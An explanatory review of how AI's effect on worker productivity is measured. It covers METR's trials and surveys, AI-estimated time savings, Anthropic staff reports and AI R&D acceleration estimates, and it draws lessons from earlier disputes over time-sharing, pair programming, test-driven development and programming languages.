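New tasks are not always trivial. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would presumably not have paid an engineer to spend four years on them, so the gain was smaller than four years of an engineer's time, but it could still have been large.

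### When the order breaks down

The inequality assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time in the best way. METR lists several reasons they may not. They may misjudge the speedup, as the developers in its first trial did, or spend time on a tool now because they expect the practice to help later. Employers may also reward the wrong things. And there is no natural way to divide a day's work into tasks.

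Such mistakes can reverse the order. Suppose AI makes B 25% slower, but the worker thinks it makes B faster and starts spending half her day on B. Her old tasks would take 8.5 hours with AI, so her uplift on old tasks is 0.94. She now finishes four A and 3.2 B, which would have taken 7.2 hours by hand, so her uplift on new tasks is 0.90. By the original formula, the value of her work falls to 0.83 times its old level, below both supposed limits.

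The philosopher Toby Ord criticized the METR economists' assumptions about value, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, a newsletter on the economics of AI. The economists replied that they had simplified, but that their main conclusion also holds under broader assumptions.

Their strictest assumption is that doing twice as much of every task doubles the value. This is often false, since a second set of charts may add little to the first. If value in the worked example were the cube root of the original formula, it would rise by a factor of only 1.21, less than the uplift on old tasks.

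Cunningham and Whitfill also define uplift in value as how many times longer a person would need to achieve the same value without AI. By that definition, the uplift is 1.78 with or without the cube root. In a version where people can take the saved time as leisure, the gain in value is at least the hours saved on old tasks and at most the hours saved on new ones. Their reply to Ord therefore works well for value measured in hours, but less well for quantities such as revenue or research results, which can rise by less than the uplift on old tasks.

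### What each kind of study measures

The same worker could produce very different results depending on how researchers studied her.

| Study design | Result for this worker |
|---|---|
| Time one set task | 1 if the task is A, 10 if it is B |
| Time the tasks she did before AI | 1.29 |
| Time the tasks she does with AI | 3.25 |
| Time the tasks she does with AI, but she withholds every B | 1 |
| Count the tasks she finishes | 3.25 (26 instead of 8) |
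| Estimate the time saved on AI-assisted tasks only | 10 |
| Ask her how much more valuable her work is | 1.78, if she judges correctly |

Trials with a set task, such as Peng's, Google's and METR's fixed-task pilot, measure the speedup on that task. They estimate uplift on old tasks only if the task is typical of what people did before AI. Even a perfectly accurate trial of B would not measure the speedup on A, where this worker spends six hours a day.

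METR's first trial came closer to measuring uplift on old tasks, because developers listed real work before they knew whether they could use AI for it. Cunningham says that most of them were not using AI at the time, so AI probably had little influence on their lists. But he warns that people in later trials would already be using AI, which would change the tasks they chose.

That makes it hard to tell which kind of uplift the second trial measured. Developers who use agents every day will list some tasks that they would never have considered doing by hand, which moves the estimate towards uplift on new tasks. Becker and colleagues reported that many of them also withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, which moves the estimate the other way.

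The way a trial averages its results matters too. METR's regressions used the logarithm of time, which gives every task equal weight, whereas the uplift formulas add up hours. Averaging logarithms for the worker in the example would give 1.78 for her old tasks and 5.9 for her new ones. (The match with her uplift in value is a coincidence of the numbers chosen.)

Counts of commits or pull requests come closer to measuring uplift on new tasks, because they include work that people took on only because it now took less effort. Bottlenecks after coding probably explain much of the gap between commits and releases on GitHub, but part of the gap could also come from developers using the tools for many small jobs that never needed a release.

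Workers in METR's 2026 survey reported a larger gain in speed than in value, as we would expect if they answered the speed question with their current tasks in mind.

Some estimates mix old and new tasks. Tamkin and McCrory of Anthropic estimated in 2025 that Claude could raise productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found that people used Claude for 11% of the work in a US catalogue of occupational tasks, weighted by wages. They estimated that it cut the time for the tasks in their sample of conversations by 80%, a fivefold speedup. Multiplying 0.11 by the natural logarithm of 5 gives about 0.17. The 11% describes work as it was before AI, but the speedup comes from requests people chose to make to Claude. METR thinks the result is probably too high, because someone who asks Claude to translate one paragraph may not get the same help with the rest of her translation work. Windfall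 Trust doubts this, because chatbots can translate or write whole documents and the tasks in the catalogue are already narrow.

### Asking an AI how long the work would have taken

A cheaper method than a randomized trial is to ask a language model how long a person would have needed to do finished work by hand. Amy Deng of METR tried this with 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions, produced by seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026. GPT-4o summarized what the agent did in each session. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have taken to produce the successful parts, leaving out failed attempts and time spent setting up agents.

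To measure the time staff spent, Deng divided each day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which they had typed at least one message. She counted a window only once even if someone was using several agents. This avoids the double counting that affected METR's second trial, but it misses the time when a developer spends half an hour reading an agent's code without typing anything.

Dividing the estimated time by the actual time gave savings factors of roughly 1.5 to 13. The central estimates for the seven people ranged from 2.1 to 11.6, with a median of 3.9. The person with the highest factor ran more than two main agents at once on average and used Claude Code for over 11 hours on a typical active day. One of his sessions, in which he asked an agent to compare 23 software tools, had a factor of 196. Running more agents at once was associated with higher factors, but Deng notes that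 the extra tasks may be less valuable.

Deng compared the model's estimates with 34 human ones. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, and most were too high. When several staff members estimated their own savings on the same work, every answer was lower than the model's central estimate. In one set of eight pull requests, about 47% of the estimated time to do the work by hand was for work that the person would not have done without AI.

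Deng calls the factors soft upper bounds on the true gain. They cover only work done with Claude Code, which was a small part of the day for some of the staff. If someone spends four hours coding at four times her old speed and four hours in meetings, her eight-hour day covers work that would once have taken 20 hours, a factor of 2.5. That factor is her uplift on new tasks. If she also split her time equally between coding and meetings before AI, her old eight-hour day would now take five hours, so her uplift on old tasks would be 1.6.

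Epoch AI, a research group, applied a similar method to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. Three models read each merged pull request and estimated how long one experienced engineer would have needed to write it without AI, and Epoch AI used the median estimate. It divided those hours equally among the days the pull request's author made commits, then added up each day's total for 41 core contributors.

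| Quarter | Days with merged work | 12 hours or more | 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The 24-hour days in the last column could come from delayed commits as well as from AI. An engineer who worked for three days and committed everything on the third would appear to have done 24 hours of work in one day. The models ranked the pull requests very similarly by how long they took, but the highest estimate for a pull request was typically 2.5 times the lowest. The share of days above any fixed threshold therefore depends heavily on how high the models' estimates are overall, and Epoch AI had no human estimates to check them against.

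The trend is more convincing than the size of any one estimate, because a constant error in scale would change every quarter's estimate by the same proportion. The 2.0% for spring 2025 represents only two days, so the rise from about 1% in late 2025 to 8% is the better comparison. Epoch AI describes its results as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built things differently.

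### From eight times the code to research output

Anthropic reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2024. (Elsewhere in the same article it gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025.) It also wrote that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much more research Anthropic's staff were producing. He treats research as a combination of code and everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. If AI speeds up only the coding, then in the simplest model

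researcher uplift = (growth in code)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

The same rule gave 1.78 in the worked example, where B had taken a quarter of the day and its output grew tenfold. Kwa assumes researchers spent half their time coding, so his answer is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift depends little on how easily code and other work can replace each other, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 for elasticities from 0.5 to 2. If code is of little use without other work, researchers would move their time away from coding, and they would write eight times as much code only if AI made them more than 20 times as fast at it. That speedup would free many hours for other work. If code can easily replace other work, they would code nearly all day, and a speedup of four or five times would be enough to write that much code. Kwa points out that this stability is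 partly luck, because the estimate varies least when code output grows by a factor close to 7.4.

Kwa then allowed for AI speeding up routine code more than important code, which lowered the estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66. His overall guess is about 2.5. He gives three plausible reasons it could be too high: AI may write longer code to do the same thing, researchers may produce code of very little use, or they may code more than they should because it has become fun. From the lines of code in METR's first trial, he very roughly estimated that AI makes code 1.83 times as long. That would cut the growth in useful code from 8 times to about 4.4 times.

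Nate Rush, who worked on METR's trials, agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible for a single researcher but thinks Kwa infers too much from one measure. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real growth in code is closer to 2.5 times. The table applies Kwa's simplest formula to all three figures.

| Share of time spent coding before AI | Code grew 8 times | Code grew 4.4 times | Code grew 2.5 times |
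|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

The estimate depends much more on the share of time spent coding, and on how much of the new code is useful, than on the elasticity. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people told him seemed reasonable, and he says a fuller analysis should vary it. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how its researchers divided their time before and after they had agents.

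Ryan Greenblatt made a lower estimate in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He guessed, with low confidence, that Anthropic's staff would have to work about 1.55 times as fast without AI for the company to be as well off as it was with AI. He distinguished this from uplift on new tasks, which is how much longer the staff's current work would take without AI. The 4 in his title came from a poll of Anthropic employees, and he complained that the company had not said which of the two measures it meant.

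That same month, Anthropic wrote that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. Kwa's estimate could still be right, because progress also depends on computing power. Using a formula from Greenblatt, he calculates that making researchers 2.83 times as productive would make research and development only 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require making researchers about 3.5 times as productive.

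Newer evidence suggests that progress has since sped up. Anthropic let METR examine internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). The assessment's main finding, as summarized in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. This makes a large gain for Anthropic's researchers more likely. But METR measured how fast the models improved, and its baseline period includes months when staff already had coding agents, so the factor of two can't be compared directly with Kwa's 2.5. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

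## Why do developers report larger gains than trials measure?

According to METR, surveys have tended to show larger gains from AI than field experiments or studies of activity records. Part of the difference arises because people misjudge how long their work takes and may mistake easier work for faster work. But even accurate answers can exceed what a trial would measure, because people may have newer tools than the trial tested or be thinking of tasks they took on only because AI reduced the work involved.

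### METR's survey

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. They included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average they had programmed for 12 years but used AI agents for only seven months.

METR asked respondents one question about speed, which was how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. It also asked three questions about value, which it defined as whatever the respondents, their teams or their leadership would find valuable. One was how many months they would have needed without AI to match the value of their last month's work. Another was what fraction of that value they would have delivered without AI. The third was how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them.

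The median answer was 3 times for speed and, depending on the question's wording, between 1.4 and 2 times for value. Someone who would have delivered half the value in a month without AI should need two months to deliver all of it, so METR expected the answers about months and fractions to match, but the answers differed noticeably. METR also expected the question about copies to get the highest answers, because several people lose time coordinating, but it saw no clear sign of this.

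METR found respondents through GitHub, university and conference directories, X, and its staff's professional networks. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Those who did may have thought more about AI than most people, or may hold unusual views on it. METR paid about 70% of the respondents, $200 each on average.

METR checked whether each person's answers were consistent by giving points for problems such as working time that added up to 150% or more, or answers on speed and value that pointed in opposite directions. It removed the 10 people with the most points from the original 359. Only about a third of respondents had no problems. Most of the main results held up when METR made the cutoff stricter or looser, though the median for speed was more sensitive to the change. Consistency is also a weak test of accuracy, because someone who wrongly believes that AI doubles the value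 of her work would pass if all her answers reflected that belief.

Seven people gave at least two estimates of 10 times or more for their gain in value, and METR examined their cases. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described agents doing things that METR doubted agents could do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing a lot of productive work, but METR thought this increased speed or quantity more than value. The last two gave too little information to judge.

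METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They know about METR's earlier finding that developers overestimate AI's help, so they may have corrected their answers towards the truth, or corrected them too far. They may also do different work from other respondents, or have less freedom to switch to tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, which would mean other groups' answers are too high. But if its staff do different work, every group's answers could be right. It's unclear which explanation is right, because METR did not measure what respondents produced.

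### Mistakes about time and effort

METR knows of only one study in which researchers collected both beliefs and field-experiment results from the same people on the same measure. In that study, METR's own first trial, 16 developers thought AI had cut their time by 20% when it had added 19%.

Other surveys can be corrected for this error, but the result depends on whether the error is treated as a ratio or a difference in percentage points. The developers' tasks took about 1.49 times as long with AI as they believed (1.19 divided by 0.80). If the people in METR's survey were wrong by the same ratio, their reported threefold gain in speed would be twofold. If they were wrong by the same 39 percentage points, the 67% time saving implied by a threefold gain would be 28%, which is a 1.4-fold gain. The error was also measured in a few people using the tools of early 2025 on code they knew well,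 so it doesn't show how wrong people are now.

Work that takes less effort may also feel as if it takes less time, though the evidence for this is indirect. Anthropic (2025) surveyed its own engineers and researchers, who said they would not have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves. Developers in METR's second trial described working without AI as painful. These answers show that AI can make work more pleasant, but not that people mistake this for speed. Reports on effort in the first trial were mixed. Researchers could test the idea by having developers rate the effort of each timed task, then checking whether they overestimate AI's time savings most on the tasks that felt easiest.

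A developer who makes either mistake misreports how much time the tool saves. She may still be right to value the tool, because less tiring work is a benefit even when it isn't faster.

### Accurate answers about other tasks and tools

An accurate answer can also far exceed a trial's result if someone counts work she would never have done without AI. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of her week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If AI doesn't help with her other 36 hours of work, the whole week's work would take 36 + 120 = 156 hours without it, so she could truthfully report that AI makes her 3.9 times as fast. A trial that timed her usual work would find no gain.

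The gap between speed and value in METR's survey supports this explanation, as does Anthropic's 2025 survey, in which staff estimated that 27% of their work with Claude would not have been done otherwise. But METR had expected a larger gap than it found. People may take on fewer of these extra tasks than METR assumed, or leave some of them out when they think about speed.

The surveys also generally cover newer tools than the experiments do. The most relevant surveys mostly date from 2025 or later, compared with 2024 or earlier for most of the most relevant experiments, apart from METR's two trials. METR's respondents reported a median 2x gain in value for March 2026, but only 1.3x when they looked back to March 2025.

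The survey's earlier date falls within METR's first trial, whose developers worked at 0.84 times their normal rate when they could use AI. Newer tools could therefore explain why respondents report 2 times now, up from 1.3, but not why they remember a gain from a period when the trial found a loss. The gap between 1.3 and 0.84 isn't purely due to misjudging AI's help, because the two groups did different work and memories of a year ago are unreliable. But it is about the size one would expect if respondents misjudged that help as the trial's developers did, who believed AI had cut their time by 20%, equivalent to working at 1.25 times their normal rate.

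### What Anthropic's staff report

AI companies are especially interested in these estimates because they want to know whether AI is speeding up AI development. Anthropic's staff have reported rapidly growing gains.

| Period | Respondents | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024, recalled a year later | 132 engineers and researchers | How much more they got done in the same time | 20% more on average |
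| August 2025 | The same 132 | The same | 50% more on average |
| March 2026 | 130 members of research teams | Output with the Mythos Preview model compared with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway | 4 times (median) |
| October 2026 | Staff voting with emoji on Slack | Speed at their own work with the strongest internal model | About 12 times on average |

Better models probably account for some of this growth, but the questions, the respondents and the type of average also changed. If five people answer 2, 3, 4, 6 and 45, the median is 4 and the mean is 12, so a few very high answers can raise the October figure a lot.

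Anthropic's 2025 *Claude at Work Survey* was not anonymous. Anthropic asked for respondents' names in the first question, and it acknowledges that staff may have exaggerated the benefits of their employer's product. About half of the respondents answered a general invitation on Slack. The rest were among 207 people the researchers messaged directly, 31% of whom replied.

Respondents chose their gain from ranges such as 20% to 40%, and a single option covered every gain above 100%. Since 14% of them chose that option, the average depends on the number assigned to it. Counting their gain as 300% instead of 100% would raise the average by 28 percentage points.

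New tasks may also account for much of the reported gain. Anthropic staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work, and that 27% of that work would not have happened without it. If both percentages are shares of output, about 16% of everything they produced was extra work. Excluding it would reduce the reported gain from 50% to about 26%. Anthropic also found that merged pull requests per engineer rose 67% when its engineers adopted Claude Code, and treats this as rough support for the survey. But that count also includes the extra work, and Anthropic had no comparison group.

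The March 2026 poll came closer to measuring what a trial measures, because it covered projects that people would have worked on with or without AI. Anthropic still expects that the true gain was somewhat below 4 times, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition and METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

### Faster people and faster models

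Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing the risks of more capable models, commits the company to watching for dramatically faster progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the policy's threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Staff surveys are only indirect evidence of how fast the models improve.

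Anthropic nevertheless used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report to support the claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticized the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion based on the report alone, but other evidence about the model persuaded it to agree. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the survey as non-public evidence, so outsiders could not examine it.

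By August 2026, Anthropic's own estimate was close to the threshold. Its public risk report put the speedup of its research at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low in July, but considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Cotra reports that Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it had already done so, based on METR's assessment of the company, published the same week.

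In its November assessment, METR addressed the question mainly by examining the models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team's main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index had risen at about 1.9 times its earlier rate.

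Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower number, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

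METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this judgment very uncertain. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more of them. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

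In the same assessment, METR treated the Slack votes, which averaged a 12-fold gain, as very loose evidence. The votes don't contradict the finding that models were improving about twice as fast, because a researcher may set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day but still have to wait for the computers to run it, and many experiments lead nowhere.

Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the assessment team, tried to calculate how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace. Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better algorithms. If the two had contributed equally in the past and compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra also assumes that researchers' labor and the compute for their experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms.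 Under that assumption, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labor. With both contributions equal, the calculation is

required researcher speedup = (2 × acceleration of models − 1)²

| Acceleration of models | Acceleration of algorithms | Required researcher speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

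Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of research and development would take a speedup of 4 to 9 times, which she raises to about 10 because discoveries become harder to make as research speeds up. She remarks that this is surprisingly close to the 12 times that staff reported, but the match is only weak support for their estimate. The required speedup ranges from under 3 times to 25 times across METR's plausible range for the acceleration, which is 1.3 to 3 times. The calculation also assumes that AI caused all of the acceleration. The answer depends heavily on the model as well, since Kwa estimates that doubling the pace would take a speedup of only about 3.5 times.

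### Better questions and better-placed respondents

METR recommends that AI companies define carefully what they want to measure, and ask about value instead of speed. But value is harder to judge, and METR got different medians from its three versions of the question, so a company would have to keep the wording the same across surveys to see a trend. METR also recommends larger samples, and in its review of the February risk report it asked for finer answer options.

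It would also prefer that companies ask managers or in-house productivity researchers instead of the people using the tools. Managers can compare what several employees deliver, and they may be less impressed by how quickly a task seemed to go. But they also can't see what their teams would have produced without AI. In METR's first trial, economists and machine-learning specialists predicted larger time savings than the developers did, so expertise alone did not help. Unlike those experts, managers would at least know the people and the work. Redwood Research suggests that a third party survey employees, managers and company leaders, which would reduce the pressure on staff to praise their employer's product.

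The median respondent to METR's survey also said she would give up 29% of her salary to keep her AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, because most of the value of an employee's work goes to her employer, and because some people said they would give up more than their estimated salary. It proposes also asking employers, and actually taking away some respondents' access for a month so that careless answers have consequences. Asking about other useful tools would provide a comparison, because the 29% would be little evidence about AI in particular if people would give up just as much for their calendar software.

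METR would like to survey the same people again. The respondents forecast a median gain in value of 2.5 times for March 2027, and METR could compare that forecast with the gain they report then. Even if the two figures match, both could be too high. After its second trial, METR suggested combining questionnaires with time-use studies, which record how people spend their working day. These would show whether people who report large gains have shifted their hours towards the tasks that AI speeds up most.

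## What did earlier disputes over programming practices show?

Researchers have disagreed about programmers' tools and habits since the 1960s. The disputes over interactive computing, pair programming, writing tests before code, and the choice of programming language resemble the one over AI. Researchers did not settle on a single figure for the effect in any of these disputes, but they did learn a good deal about why their results conflicted.

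### Interactive computing and the 28-to-1 programmer

In the mid-1960s, many programmers handed their work to a computer center and waited hours for the results, which was called batch processing. Time-sharing let many people use one computer from their own terminals and see results immediately. It usually cost more, so managers wanted to know whether it saved enough of their programmers' time to justify the expense. Most programmers who had tried both seemed enthusiastic about time-sharing, while critics expected it to make them lazy and careless.

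Sackman, Erikson and Grant (1968), in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance*, reported two of the first controlled experiments on the question. In the main experiment, 12 programmers with an average of seven years' experience each wrote and debugged two programs, one to evaluate algebraic equations and one to find the path through a maze. Each person debugged one program interactively and the other with a simulated two-hour wait for every run.

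The researchers reported that people debugged 50% to 300% faster when they worked interactively. But the researchers counted waiting time as working time, so part of the gain came from that definition. Studies of AI agents have a similar problem, because the result depends on whether researchers count the time an agent runs by itself.

The statistical result also depended on the analysis. The raw hours showed no significant difference. Taking square roots, which reduces the influence of very slow people, made the difference significant at the 10% level. Adjusting for how long each person had taken to write the code brought it to the 2.5% level. In the second experiment, nine trainees also debugged faster interactively, but the difference was significant only at the 13% level.

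The effect of the tool was hard to detect because the programmers differed so much. The slowest took 170 hours to debug the algebra program, and the fastest took 6. This 28-to-1 ratio became much more famous than the comparison the experiment was designed to make.

The ratio is also misleading, as Prechelt (1999) explained in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*. It mixes people who worked interactively with people who had to wait, and within either group the largest ratio was 14 to 1. Three of the 12 also used low-level assembly language instead of the recommended language, and two of those three were the slowest of all. Without them, the ratio falls to 9.5 to 1.

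Prechelt then collected 1,491 work times from 61 experiments or parts of experiments. People in the slower half of a group typically took about twice as long as people in the faster half, and the standard deviation of work times was about half the average. One can use that figure to estimate how many people a trial needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% threshold, a common rule of thumb is

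people per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference between averages)²

After a rough correction for chance, only half the experiments in Prechelt's collection found an effect larger than 14%. Detecting a 14% difference when the standard deviation is 50% takes about 200 people in each group. Google's AI trial had 96 people in total, which helps explain why its estimate was imprecise. METR needed fewer people because it randomized tasks rather than people.

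The best-known AI result is unusually large compared with the effects in Prechelt's collection. He measured how much longer the slower group took than the faster one. By that measure, the control group in Peng's trial took 127% longer than the Copilot group, while only about a tenth of the effects in the collection were above 100%, even before the correction. Prechelt suspected that very large effects came from tasks that favored one method, or from experiments that isolated one narrow part of the work. Becker and colleagues made much the same objection to Peng's web-server exercise.

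Time-sharing shortened the wait for results, but programmers still wrote all their own code. A coding assistant, by contrast, produces code that someone has to check, so it can add work as well as remove it.

### Pair programming

In pair programming, two people work on the same code at one computer. Some advocates said that pairs wrote better code in about half the time. Even then, a pair would use as many working hours as one person, because

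change in effort = 2 × (1 + change in duration) − 1

In *Evaluating Pair Programming with Respect to System Complexity and Programmer Expertise* (2007), Arisholm, Gallis and colleagues tested pair programming with 295 Java consultants from 29 companies in Norway, Sweden and the UK. They hired each consultant for one day to modify a small program with either a simple or a complex design. Of the consultants, 99 worked alone and the rest formed 98 pairs.

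On average, the pairs took 8% less time and produced 7% more correct solutions, but because two people were working, they used 84% more effort. These averages combine much larger effects in opposite directions. The table gives the detailed results, which Hannay, Dybå and colleagues (2009) reproduced in *The effectiveness of pair programming*.

| Programmers | Design | Time | Effort | Correct solutions |
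|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | Simple | +4% | +109% | +32% |
| Junior | Complex | +6% | +112% | +149% |
| Intermediate | Simple | −39% | +22% | −29% |
| Intermediate | Complex | −16% | +68% | +92% |
| Senior | Simple | −23% | +55% | −13% |
| Senior | Complex | +8% | +115% | −2% |

A study of junior programmers alone would have found that pairing was slightly harmful if it measured time, but that it had a large benefit if it counted correct solutions. Intermediate programmers finished the simple program much sooner in pairs, but they got it right less often. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one factor depends on the level of another.

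The 149% increase looks less extraordinary given its low baseline. Only 34% of juniors working alone solved the complex version correctly, so the increase implies that about 85% of junior pairs did, compared with 81% of seniors working alone. The individual rows are also imprecise because each includes, on average, about 16 pairs.

Peng's trial timed only programs that passed the tests, so it could not have shown a tradeoff between speed and correctness like the one in the third row. Studies that count pull requests could miss it too.

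Hannay and colleagues pooled 18 experiments, including Arisholm's, and found that on average pairing improved quality by 0.33 standard deviations and shortened completion time by 0.54. But the results varied widely. The calculation used earlier for Maier's AI meta-analysis puts the true effect on time in a new study between about −0.6 and 1.7, where a negative value means pairing slowed the work. That range is about as wide as the one for AI, and both include substantial harm.

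Publication bias may also explain part of the quality gain. When the researchers used a standard method to fill in six apparently missing studies, the estimate fell from 0.33 to 0.07. They warned that other differences between small and large studies could also make results appear to be missing.

Thirteen of the 18 experiments used only students, but the difference between students and professionals did not explain the conflicting results. Hannay and colleagues suspected expertise and task complexity instead, although only two of the 18 had formally tested for moderators. One was Arisholm's, and the other, with 20 students, found almost no relationship between a task's complexity and the extra effort that pairing took. Hannay and colleagues concluded that the question of whether pairs are better than individuals is too imprecise to be meaningful.

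The extra work in pair programming is easier to see than the extra work in using AI. A manager knows that a second programmer is working on the task and can decide whether more correct solutions are worth 84% more effort. With AI, much of the extra work may fall on reviewers and future maintainers, whose time most trials did not record.

### Which part of test-driven development mattered?

In test-driven development, a programmer first writes a small test that fails, then just enough code to pass it. She then tidies up the code and repeats the cycle, ideally every five to ten minutes. Kent Beck, who wrote a 2003 book on the method, acknowledged that no study had clearly shown it to be better than the alternatives, but he considered the anecdotal evidence overwhelming.

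Ten years later, Rafique and Mišić (2013) pooled 27 studies in *The Effects of Test-Driven Development on External Quality and Productivity*. They found a small improvement in quality and little or no effect on productivity. The method improved quality much more in companies than in universities, but it also reduced productivity much more. The setting mattered, as it did in Maier's AI meta-analysis, so results from students would have been a poor guide to either effect in companies.

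*What Do We (Really) Know about Test-Driven Development?* (Karac and Turhan, 2018) compared six reviews, including Rafique and Mišić's. Five found better quality, and the sixth found either an improvement or no difference. On productivity, four were inconclusive, one found a loss, and one found a loss or no difference.

Studies of test-driven development may disagree partly because of their control groups. Karac and Turhan describe an argument by Pančur and Ciglarič that many experiments compared people using test-driven development with people who wrote large amounts of code before testing, or sometimes wrote no tests. Those experiments changed both the order of the work and the size of each step, so they could not show which one helped. Similarly, Rafique and Mišić found that productivity fell more when the test-driven group spent much more effort on testing than the control group did.

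Developers who said they used test-driven development often didn't. Karac and Turhan cite a study that monitored 416 developers for more than 24,000 hours and found that they followed the practice in only 12% of the projects where they claimed to use it. AI trials have a milder version of this problem, since some developers in METR's first trial didn't use the AI tools when they could have.

Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues (2016), in *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process*, therefore measured what people did instead of which method they were supposed to follow. They recorded 39 professionals at workshops held by two companies and analyzed 82 completed tasks. Software logged each cycle of testing and coding, and the researchers calculated four things:

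- the typical length of a cycle
- how much the length varied
- the share of cycles that began with a test
- the share spent on reorganizing existing code

People whose cycles were shorter and steadier tended to write code that was more correct. Writing the test first made so little difference that the researchers' selection procedure dropped it from the final models of both quality and productivity. In the quality model, shortening the cycle from about 50 minutes, the longest observed, to the average of 8 was associated with an improvement of about 14 percentage points. The benefits credited to test-driven development may therefore come from working in small steps, which people can also do when they write tests afterwards.

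The evidence for this is modest. The final models explained only 12% of the variation in quality and 10% of the variation in productivity. Nobody assigned people to short or long cycles, so better programmers may have worked in shorter ones. In the productivity model, neither cycle length nor steadiness was statistically significant by itself.

Researchers studying AI could also credit the wrong part of a tool. In Shen and Tamkin's pilot, for example, much of the time that AI saved may have come from simple syntax reminders. The parts of an AI tool are harder to separate than those of test-driven development. A programmer doing test-driven development decides both when to test and how large a step to take, so researchers can vary one without the other, whereas a company may change a coding agent's model, instructions and interface in a single update.

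### Programming languages and bugs

*A Large Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in GitHub* (Ray, Posnett and colleagues, 2014) examined 729 projects in 17 languages. The researchers counted a commit as a bug fix if its description contained a word such as "error", "bug" or "fix". They then tested whether projects in some languages had more of these commits than average, after adjusting for the projects' age, size, total commits and number of developers.

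Eleven languages differed significantly from the average in bug-fixing commits. The estimates in the 2017 journal version imply that Haskell projects had about 23% fewer than average and C++ projects about 20% more. Ray's group called the effects small, because other factors explained most of the variation. They also warned that the cause might be something other than the language, such as the kind of person who prefers it.

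Many readers ignored the warning. *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality* (Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2019) examined how later papers cited the study. Of the 30 that discussed its results, 26 used language implying cause and effect, including two by members of the original team.

Berger and colleagues then checked the results in stages. Using the original data and some of the original code, they found a significant association for 10 of the 11 languages. After they cleaned the data, the association remained significant for seven. They also had independent developers check the labels and estimated that 36% of the commits labeled as bug fixes were not bug fixes. After they corrected for these errors and for testing many languages at once, only four languages still differed from the average, by very small amounts.

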